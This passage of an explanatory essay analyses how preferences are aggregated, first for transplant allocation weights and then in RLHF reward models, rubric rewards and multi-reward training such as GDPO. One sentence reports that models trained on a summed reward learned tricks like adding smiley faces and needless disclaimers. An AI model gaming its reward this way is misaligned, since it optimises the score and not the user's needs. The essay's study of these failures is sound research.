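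The greedy rule closes 77% of the gap in utility between current policy and the hindsight optimum, and the optimised policy closes 84%. These percentages don't depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. So most of the improvement was available by asking people only whether years of life matter. About nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain in utility over current policy comes from years of life. Waiting-list survival has the second-highest weight but is almost the same under all four policies, so it barely affects their ranking.

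Elicitation may still have affected particular patients. Compared with the greedy rule, the optimised policy raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from poor communities and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients, but yields 0.11 fewer years of life per heart. Many people would consider that a good exchange. But the researchers did not report a policy optimised for equal weights, or for weights a committee might have guessed, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the participants' answers or simply from including fairness in the objective.

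The gains in years of life are also estimates, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The simulation relies instead on statistical models of survival. The greedy and optimised policies choose patients by predicted years of life and current policy does not, so errors in the predictions could exaggerate these policies' advantage over current policy. The researchers fitted the survival models to records that run until 2022, so the predictions used some information that nobody had in 2019.

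### Who took part

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited 26 participants from academic communities. Fourteen had a doctorate, and all but one had at least a bachelor's degree. Fifteen lived in the Northeast of the United States, one in the South and two abroad. The published demographics don't show whether any were transplant patients, surgeons or relatives of donors.

Another 22 people gave up on the questionnaire, after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. If they stopped because they were busy, excluding them does little harm. But some may have stopped because they thought it wrong to trade deaths against miles or found the questions too confusing. In that case, the average represents only people who are comfortable with such questions.

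The researchers point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large transplant centres in the country. But the participants did not represent those centres, so the comparison does little to show whose values the weights reflect. The study is much stronger as a test of the method than as a guide to what Americans want from heart allocation.

If the weights determined real policy, participants would also have a reason to misreport them. Suppose nine people give an attribute a weight of 0.3 and a tenth wants the group's average to be 0.37. The tenth can get that average by reporting a weight of 1. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), a position paper by largely the same team, warns that badly designed elicitation can distort a community's values. It recommends using mechanism design, the theory of designing rules for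 people who act in their own interest, to guide both the questions and how the answers are combined.

### Averaging weights compares people

Zilberstein and colleagues average the participants' weights and describe the result as maximising average welfare. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal welfare weights, so it needs a common scale for different people's utilities. The researchers use two scales in different parts of their method, one in which each person's weights add up to 1 and another in which the squares of those weights add up to 1. The two scales are equivalent for a single person but can produce different averages across people.

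Suppose Ann cares only about years of life, so her weights on years of life and fairness are (1, 0), and Ben cares equally about both, so his are (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.75, 0.25). If we first scale each person's weights to unit length, Ben's become (0.71, 0.71), Ann's stay the same, and the average is (0.85, 0.35). To compare the two averages, we rescale the second to add up to 1, which gives years of life a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.75.

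The difference between the two averages can change a decision. A policy might gain 2.7 points of fairness for every point of years of life it gives up, with both on a scale from worst to best. That policy is acceptable under the second average, which requires only 2.4 points, but not under the first, which requires at least 3.

Scaling each person's weights to unit length gives more total weight to people who care about many objectives. Ben's two weights now add up to 1.41, while Ann's still add up to 1. With six objectives, someone who cares equally about all of them would have a total weight of 2.45. People's answers don't show that those who care about many objectives gain more from a good transplant system than those who care about only one.

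Both scales set each person's best option to 1, but they draw that option from different lists. When the weights add up to 1, the best option is an outcome that is perfect on every objective. When the weights have unit length, it is the person's favourite among the outcomes in the questionnaire, where a high score on one objective means lower scores on others. The researchers describe averaging the unit-length weights, although the weights they report add up to 1. They acknowledge that the group needs a common normalisation, but don't argue that either scale treats people fairly.

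### The lung allocation score

Continuous distribution is already in use for lungs, where it replaced an older score in March 2023, according to *An early nationwide analysis on the continuous distribution of lung-involved multiorgan transplantation* (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026). To help develop the weights, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), OPTN's contractor, analysed thousands of past allocations to infer which preferences the old policy implied. It then used the analytic hierarchy process to help the lung committee and the public revisit those value judgments.

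In November 2025, OPTN's board raised the lung policy's weight on placement efficiency, which favours patients near the donor, and reduced the other weights proportionally. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights before and after the change.

| Part of the lung score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
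| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The number of organs going to patients out of the official order had risen after the new system began, and the board wanted to reduce it. It hoped shorter distances would make the order easier to follow. The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

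The board raised the weight from 10% to 15% and also changed how points depend on distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 more points than one 1,000 nautical miles away. The difference is now 9 points, about seven times as large, although the weight rose by only half.

Suppose a type O donor's lungs would suit two patients who differ only in blood type and distance. One has blood type O, which is hard to match, and is 1,000 nautical miles away. The other has type AB and is 400 nautical miles away. The type O patient used to rank first, with 5 points for blood type against a 1.25-point disadvantage for distance. Now the type AB patient ranks first, because the type O patient gets only 4.72 points for blood type and has a 9-point disadvantage for distance. Someone who had agreed to a 15% weight for distance would not have known which of these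 patients they were choosing.

In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote that OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The foundation cited statistical modelling that predicts more deaths on the waiting list, especially among hard-to-match patients, and argued that the problem of organs being allocated out of order has largely resolved itself. A study in the journal *CHEST*, reported by RT Magazine, also found that hard-to-match patients lose priority when distance counts for more. The public helped to set the original weights, but the board could override them in an emergency vote, much like the benevolent dictator in Keeney's theory.

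The episode partly supports asking about outcomes. People who compared blood type with distance could not have known how their answers would affect compliance with the official order. But questions about outcomes would not have revealed the problem either unless someone had included compliance among the objectives.

OPTN had been preparing a similar score for hearts and ran its own exercise on the public's priorities in winter 2024, as OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) describes. In July 2025 the federal government told OPTN to pause the work because of the same concern about organs going to patients out of order. The heart committee's chair expected the pause to last up to about a year, according to OPTN's minutes of a September 2025 meeting.

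### Voting with models of the stakeholders

An older project, WeBuildAI, combined stakeholders' preferences in another way. In the late 2010s, its researchers worked with a service that transports donated food. The service had to balance efficiency against equity when deciding where to send each donation. Stakeholders compared possible decisions, and a computer used the comparisons to build a model of each person's views. The models then voted on the participants' behalf. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved their view of the service's fairness.

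A vote based on rankings avoids the choice between weights that add up to 1 and weights of unit length, but it treats slight and strong preferences alike. The project also asked stakeholders about individual decisions, so they had to predict for themselves the combined effect of those decisions across the whole service.

Such systems have not become a standard tool. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, note that participatory methods remain largely tied to particular settings. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a study of algorithms that assign students to schools, makes the more basic criticism that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, and argues that people need more expressive ways to take part. In the heart study, for example, a participant who thought the country should recruit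 more donors could only choose between two ways of distributing the hearts it already had.

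## Rewards learned from many people's pooled comparisons

The heart transplant study and WeBuildAI both modelled each participant separately and then combined the models. Ordinary RLHF instead fits one reward model to everyone's pooled choices. The developer never picks a normalisation rule or welfare weights, but the fitting procedure still determines whose preferences prevail when people disagree.

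### Choice noise as the unit of utility

Suppose the clinic asks equal numbers of patients and managers to choose between Fast and Careful, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own. The chance that a person chooses Fast is then

σ(c × (utility of Fast − utility of Careful)),

where σ converts a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and c is the person's consistency. Someone with a consistency of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very high consistency almost always chooses the option they prefer.

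If everyone has a consistency of 5, patients choose Fast 4.7% of the time and managers choose it 98.2% of the time. The pooled share for Fast is 51.5%, so the reward model gives Fast a slightly higher score. Now suppose the managers answer with a consistency of 2, perhaps because they label policies in a hurry. They then choose Fast only 83.2% of the time and the pooled share falls to 44.0%, so the learned reward favours Careful even though nobody's preferences have changed.

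The two options tie when the patients' consistency times 0.6 equals the managers' consistency times 0.8, so Careful wins if the patients' consistency is more than 4/3 of the managers'. The same ratio was the threshold in Harsanyi's weighted sum. With two equal groups and two options, consistency therefore has exactly the effect of a welfare weight.

People sometimes answer more consistently when they care more, which could be a defense of this. But consistency also depends on attention, reading speed and the clarity of the question, and the choices don't separate these causes. A manager with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a consistency of 2 makes the same choices as one with utilities of 0.36 and 0.04 and a consistency of 5.

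The level of noise can change which option wins, even if everyone is equally noisy. Suppose 55% of the annotators are patients. Fast has the higher total utility, because 0.45 × 0.8 is more than 0.55 × 0.6. At a consistency of 1, the pooled share for Fast is 50.5%, so Fast wins, as it does in the sum. At a consistency of 5, its share is 46.8%, and Careful wins. When people are very noisy, the amount by which their choice probabilities differ from 50% is nearly proportional to their utility differences, so pooling approximates a sum. When they are very consistent, each person in effect votes for their favourite, and the larger group's favourite wins.

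### The Borda count

When there are more than two options, a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The rule gives each candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For pairwise data, the equivalent score is the share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly drawn rival.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. They assume unlimited data and let each response have any score. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which requires the model's predicted share of wins for every response to equal its actual share:

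Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so one response scores higher than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in work on rating tournament players, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2023.

The Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which Halpern and colleagues describe, is weaker than it sounds. At the clinic, each group prefers Balanced to one extreme by exactly as much as it prefers the other extreme to Balanced. Each person's chances of choosing Balanced in the two comparisons therefore add up to 1, so Balanced wins exactly half its comparisons, whatever the noise or the mix of patients and managers. Because the three responses' shares of wins average one half, Balanced can never be the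 only winner. If it gave each group 0.55 instead of 0.5, it would win at a consistency of 5, but that advantage would vanish as people became perfectly consistent.

The Borda count also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, and nobody makes mistakes. With only these two responses, the short answer wins. A developer then adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the long answer. The short answer still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the long answer beats the paraphrase every time, so its average is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70% and it gets the highest reward. This matters in practice because language models often produce near-duplicates. Procaccia and others have proposed giving each response less weight if it has close neighbours. This removes the problem, but it requires someone to decide how to measure closeness.

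Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the minority's labels as noise. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, which is the Copeland rule. At the clinic, a 51.5% majority would count the same as a unanimous one.

### Rewards that contradict everyone

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred response higher. A real reward model can still rank it lower, because it computes scores from features of the text and must fit every comparison with the same few parameters. It therefore can't set each response's score independently.

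Suppose 60% of annotators like longer answers and 40% like shorter ones, while everyone prefers the more accurate of two equally long answers. In half the data, one answer is 1 unit longer and equally accurate. In the other half, one answer is 10 units longer and 1 unit more accurate. Because the annotators care much more about length than accuracy, the longer answer wins 60% of the time in both halves. To predict 60% in the first half, a reward that is linear in length and accuracy needs a weight of 0.41 on length. In the second half, that weight adds 4.1 to the longer answer's score, which alone would predict a win rate of 98%. Bringing the prediction back to 60% takes a weight of −3.65 on accuracy. The reward is then higher for the less accurate of any two equally long answers, although every annotator prefers the more accurate one.

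A few comparisons between equally long answers would not necessarily repair this. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can occur even when the data contain every annotator's preference on every pair, and that they affect a family of loss functions besides the Bradley–Terry one. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, summarises these results and adds a second failure. Bradley–Terry fitting sometimes misses a linear reward that agrees with the majority on every pair, even though one exists. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule, based on Copeland's, that avoids both failures.

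The proof applies to fixed features, whereas developers often retrain the features along with the score. Later work extended the result to richer models, but an existence proof doesn't show how often trained reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by comparing the highest average utility any policy could reach with the average utility of the policy that training produces. The worst-case ratio of the two is the method's distortion. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same consistency β. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

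(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, however many users take part. For pooled reward learning, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this number, provided that training is free to move the policy as far as it likes.

| Consistency | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a pooled reward |
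|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because a person who never errs reveals nothing about the strength of a preference. For example, suppose consistency is 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response, while the remaining 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other response. The minority chooses a 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons, as does every other response. The average utility of a is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but no method can identify a as better from these comparisons.

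Pooled rewards can do much worse when training has to keep the policy close to the starting model. In another of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c, so the fitted rewards of the other two responses, a and b, depend mainly on how often each is chosen over c. Because a tiny minority loves b, it is chosen over c slightly more often than a is, although a has far higher average utility. The starting model almost never produces c, so training can only shift probability between a and b, and it favors b. The distortion here grows exponentially with consistency.

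RLHF usually does better than that result suggests. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to write. If both sets of responses have the same distribution and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having people compare the starting model's responses instead of reusing comparisons of another model's responses.

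The mismatch is harder to avoid on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, and Gölz and colleagues warn that it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. They prove that when the choice of one model in a pair depends on the other, the top-ranked model can be worse than another by an arbitrarily large factor.

None of these bounds covers the clinic's hurried managers. A model that assumes everyone answers with the same consistency can only fit noisier answers by assigning smaller utilities, so it counts managers with a consistency of 2 instead of 5 as having 40% as much at stake.

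### Nash equilibrium and the Nash product

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly the lowest possible distortion, even when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model. The method is named after Nash's concept of equilibrium and is unrelated to his product of gains. Instead of using a reward model, it sets up a game in which two policies each write a response, and the policy whose response people would prefer wins. It then looks for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

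At the clinic, when everyone has a consistency of 5, Fast beats Careful by 51.5% to 48.5% and Balanced by 53.2% to 46.8%. The equilibrium is to choose Fast every time, which leaves patients with a utility of 0.2. The Nash product is highest for Balanced. If no option beats all the others, as with three people whose rankings form a cycle, the equilibrium mixes several options instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily.

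### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* shows that if the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution and utilities are linear, the pooled reward is an average of people's utilities, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. People with strong, consistent preferences therefore get less weight, because a choice that someone makes 95% of the time has a variance of 0.05, while a choice equally likely to go either way has a variance of 0.25.

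This is compatible with the clinic, where the managers gained influence by being consistent, because influence rises with consistency but less than proportionally. Raising the managers' consistency from 2 to 5 multiplies their utilities, measured in units of noise, by 2.5, but increases their effect on the pooled share by only 45%.

In the paper's example of the resulting harm, 70% of users gain 1 from a new option and 30% lose a large amount M. When M is 10, the average change is −2.3, but users still choose the new option 51% of the time, so it gets the higher pooled reward. A larger M can't reverse this, because the 30% can at most reject the option every time.

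The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. It fits scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, rather than scores that match the share of people who prefer each response. On each pair, this means giving the higher score to the response that the majority prefers. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the estimator ranks responses correctly.

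The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated users. They gave GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of real Americans and had it estimate how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator disagreed with the true average utility on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% to 13% for ordinary pooled fitting, even though the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry condition. Sorting users into two groups and fitting a reward to each did better than ordinary pooled fitting but worse than the sign estimator, and using three or five groups did worse than using two.

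The improvement is worth having for such a small change, but two problems remain. In the 70/30 example the majority favours the harmful option, so the sign estimator selects it too. The estimator also averages utilities measured in units of choice noise, so with hurried managers at the clinic it would choose Careful, which is the correct choice by that measure.

### Random labelers and floors on harm

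*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a pooled model affects each person, assuming linear utilities and a system that faces the same questions after training as during it. Under these assumptions, if the system chooses between responses with the probabilities the fitted model predicts, everyone is exactly as well off, on average, as if it answered each question by picking a random labeler and following that person's choice.

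At the clinic, this system would use Fast 51.5% of the time and Careful the rest, whereas a system that maximised the sum of utilities would always use Fast. In practice, developers often train a policy hard to maximise the reward, which pushes it towards the higher-scoring option nearly every time, even when only a narrow majority favours that option.

When the system follows a random labeler and people answer without noise, nobody can gain by lying, because each answer counts only as a vote for one side and can't be exaggerated. But this method can again fail a strongly affected minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total utility has no limit when a few people care enormously and most others mildly prefer the opposite.

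They found no such extreme case in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, trolley problems, language model responses and WeBuildAI's food donations. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in the strength of their preferences rather than the direction. But the estimates of strength come from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so some of that difference could come from some people choosing more carelessly than others.

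In the language model data, which had 2,387 annotators, both the pooled model and the model that maximised total utility left some people worse off than a random choice would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total utility subject to a floor for each person. The solution amounts to a weighted sum with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. Average utility fell as they raised the floor, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

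A floor at the level of random choice doesn't depend on anyone's unit of utility, but it can be very restrictive. If the clinic can choose only between Fast and Careful, any departure from a fair coin toss puts one group below the floor. The floor works better when a system makes many kinds of decisions and can make up for a group's loss on one with a gain on another.

### What comparisons can't reveal

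A developer who prefers Nash's product or maximin to a sum can't calculate either from ordinary pooled data. The following example uses three populations, each divided into equal halves.

| Population | Utilities from X | Utilities from Y | Share choosing X | Higher product and higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | Tie |
| Divided over X | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | Y |
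| Divided over Y | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | X |

With one anonymous comparison per person, all three produce the same data. Halpern and colleagues report that this holds even if utility is linear in known features, but that asking each person for slightly more information can help. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, and asking people to pick the best of three responses can also be enough. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

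Asking each person for a second answer can help the developer tell indifference from disagreement. In a simple version, everyone compares X and Y twice, and the noise in the two answers is independent. Indifferent people give the same answer both times in half of cases, while people in a divided population with a consistency of 5 do so in 79% of cases.

Repeating the question still doesn't distinguish the second population from the third. In both, half the people prefer X by 0.4 and half prefer Y by 0.4. The populations differ only in how well off people are to begin with, and no number of comparisons can reveal that, because each person's zero is arbitrary. The developer has to add an assumption, for instance that some very bad response is worth 0 to everybody, and ask people to compare X and Y with that response. Such an assumption is the same kind of value judgment as List's fixed reference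 states.

### A separate reward for each group

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, record which group made each comparison. In their example, two equal groups rank three options in opposite orders, and each group values its first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the options. With a separate reward for each group, the middle option scores 0.5 for both, so maximin and the product of the groups' rewards both select it.

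To learn each group's reward from limited data, Zhong and colleagues assume that all groups' preferences are combinations of a few common factors, which everyone's comparisons help to identify. The designer then chooses whether to maximise the average, the product or the minimum of the groups' rewards. To allow for estimation error, their algorithm evaluates each policy using the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data.

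Each group's reward still needs a unit and a zero. The unit again comes from the group's choice noise. To set the zero, Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every group's reward, large enough to make all rewards positive. They acknowledge that this constant cancels out of every comparison but can change which policy is best. At the clinic, the product favours Balanced, but it favours Fast if we add more than 0.7 to both groups' utilities. Because the constant is the same for every group, the formula also implies that all groups are equally well off with a response whose features are all zero. This is a substantial claim about welfare, and it rests on a coding convention.

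The clinic example shows how noise affects the three objectives. Suppose the developer sets the hopeless policy's reward to zero and learns each group's reward perfectly, so that each reward equals the group's utility times its consistency. The patients' consistency stays at 5 throughout.

| Managers' consistency | Managers' rewards (Fast, Balanced, Careful) | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
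|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 | Fast | Balanced | Balanced |
| 1.5 | 1.35, 0.75, 0.15 | Careful | Balanced | Fast |

The patients' rewards are 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. When managers answer carelessly, they appear to have little at stake under the sum, so the patients' favourite wins. Under maximin, the same managers appear badly off, so the managers' favourite wins. Only the product gives the same result whether or not the managers answer carelessly, and only because the zero is fixed.

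In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use maximin without knowing who belongs to which group. Their algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting a reward to each group's choices, then trains a policy to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. They prove that a single reward can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences, and report that their method works well with the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B when preferences are diverse. But comparisons don't determine a zero point or a common unit for the groups' rewards, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on how the developer sets the scales.

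*MPO* (2025), which proposes merging policies that developers have already trained for different preferences, notes that training several separate reward models takes a lot of resources and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. People may also try to manipulate the result. If the rewards are summed, someone can easily gain influence by answering with perfect consistency, so that they appear to care a great deal.

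### Who answers the questions

In pooled training, each comparison counts equally, so a person who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the weight of a person who labels 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the developer therefore sets welfare weights whenever it recruits labelers. At the clinic, when everyone has a consistency of 5, the pooled reward switches from Fast to Careful once patients make up more than 51.6% of the pool, so a staffing agency could change the policy without knowing it.

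Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make this choice explicit for developers who replace many human labels with a language model's predictions. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so developers must decide where to collect a limited number of human labels. The method scores each person between 0 and 1 for how accurately the training data represent their choices, then requests the labels that most increase a weighted total of these scores. The total gives more weight to groups the developer designates and to improvements for people with low scores.

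One test used human labels for 20% of comparisons and gave a designated tenth of the people about twice the usual weight. This closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between a policy trained only on the language model's labels and one trained entirely on correct labels. The people were simulated, and their labels came from a synthetic dataset.

The scores can be compared between people because they measure prediction errors rather than welfare. A developer can therefore make sure that the data represent everyone equally accurately without having to compare people's welfare. But when two people disagree, the developer still has to decide between them, even with accurate data about both.

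Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the developer should not make this decision alone. They observe that the people a system affects usually do not label its training data, but may have views about who should label it and which labels to use. A group might also deserve different weights at different stages, for example more say over whether to build a triage system than over how to collect its data. They suggest that the public should set the weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advice.

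## Weighted criteria under strong optimisation

Fitting one reward to pooled comparisons leaves the trade-off between truth, politeness and other qualities to a statistical procedure. A developer who wants more control can score each quality separately and set the weights directly, as an analyst does in multi-attribute utility theory. The resulting formula may rank familiar answers as people would, but training searches for answers that score higher than any of these, and the formula may rank those badly.

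### Sums and rubrics

The simplest version trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then adds their scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, call such averaging common practice and illustrate a weakness with an example in which a prisoner asks a chatbot about common ways to escape from a county jail. One answer recommends destroying the building and everyone awful inside it, while another mentions broken windows and warns that this could cause harm. If the first answer scores higher on helpfulness by as much as it scores lower on harmlessness, the two get the same reward.

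A rubric has many criteria, each with its own weight. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, which cover five aspects of an answer's quality. Leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were still a third lower than their average.

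HealthBench is meant for testing models, but researchers also use it to train them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested it on another 1,000. The model scored 34.8% when the language model judging its answers during training had the physicians' rubrics, and 23.9% when the judge had no rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), which looks for an alternative to a single summed score, trains on 4,000 of the conversations and tests on the rest. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that using rewards a program can check for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

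For most of their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label them by importance. They then set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the weighted-sum version, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

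Under this formula, an answer that fails an essential criterion can outscore one that meets it. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, plus two important and three optional criteria, with weights totalling 3.3. An answer that meets everything except the essential criterion gets 2.3/3.3, or 0.70. An answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance and does nothing else gets 0.30. Hand-set weights are also open to the range and splitting biases found in elicitation.

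Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and had it assign an overall score from 1 to 10. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A judge that sees the whole rubric can give a low score to a response that fails to recommend calling an ambulance, even if the response has five minor merits. But the score doesn't show how the judge traded one criterion against another, so the developer loses the control that the weights were meant to provide.

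### A steeper penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero and colleagues keep the sum but change the curve for each criterion. They borrow from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe someone whose first piece of bread is enormously valuable and whose hundredth is worth almost nothing. In a method they first circulated in 2025, a score r becomes

- ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above a threshold τ,
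- β(r − τ) if r is at or below it.

They found this version best, with τ = 0 and β = 2. A more general formula lets the designer choose how quickly the upper part flattens.

Suppose one answer scores 3 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both, so each totals 1. Transforming only the harmlessness scores, as the researchers did in their main experiment, lowers the first total to 3 − 4 = −1 and the second to 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91.

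A larger language model compared answers from a model with 2 billion parameters trained on this reward with answers from one trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the first model won about 34% of the comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of those that had a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of those that had a winner. The model trained on the plain sum had also learned tricks such as adding smiley faces and long disclaimers to answers that did not need them.

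The steeper penalty seems to have accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers used only the flattening, the model became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that had a winner. With only the penalty, its win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, about as good overall as the full method.

The method only partly returns to the richer utility functions of decision analysis, because it makes the reward nonlinear in one attribute but still adds the attributes together. An answer that scores −2 on harmlessness still gets a higher reward if it is more helpful, even if it explains how to make a poison. The multiplicative form can make helpfulness worth less in a harmful answer. The threshold τ does not mark a level of harm that anyone has declared acceptable, since the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary and the researchers chose τ by trying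 several values.

### How scaling changes the weights

The scales of the scores also affect the result. Suppose a developer scores truth from 0 to 1 and tone from 0 to 10, and weights truth at 0.8 and tone at 0.2.

| | Truth | Tone | Weighted sum | Truth in standard deviations | Tone in standard deviations | Weighted sum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 5 | 1.72 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
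| Answer B | 0.5 | 7 | 1.80 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

B gets the higher total in the first sum, although A is much more truthful and truth has four times the weight of tone. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for truth scores and 2 for tone scores, a typical difference in truth changes the total by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while a typical difference in tone changes it by 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding gives truth the influence the developer intended, and A then gets the higher total.

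*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate a sum for this reason. It uses a remedy that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed in *GDPO*. *GDPO* starts from GRPO, a popular training algorithm in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages that answer.

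Adding the rewards before scaling them also loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each facing two pass-or-fail tests, and the first answer fails both. The second answer's advantage is 0.71 whether it passes one test or both, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the rewards. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, scales each reward separately within the group and then adds them, so the advantage is 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both. A final step rescales the results across many prompts.

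In one experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct mathematical answers and for keeping them short. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 29.4% right when trained with GDPO and 23.1% when trained with GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of answers with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. The differences were smaller with larger models, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few tests.

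GDPO applies the equal-variance rule to criteria instead of people, and it has the same weakness of depending on which options are in the group. If truth scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.90 to 0.92 in another, the top answer gets roughly the same credit for truth in both. A weight should shrink when the range shrinks, which was the assumption behind the experiments on apartments and cars. GDPO keeps the weight fixed, so it can strongly reward differences that nobody cares about.

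Even correctly scaled weights don't always determine what a model learns first. Keeping answers short is easier than solving competition problems, and models in these experiments learned to do it almost perfectly within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often AIME answers were too long, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

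What worked better was to reward a short answer only if it was also correct. The reward is then

correct + correct × short,

where each term is 1 or 0. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this training, the model had got 55.4% right and had exceeded the limit 86% of the time. Unlike the Inada transformation, this reward is not additive. It resembles the utility function in the telephone number example, where helpfulness is worthless in a false answer.

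### What the reward leaves out

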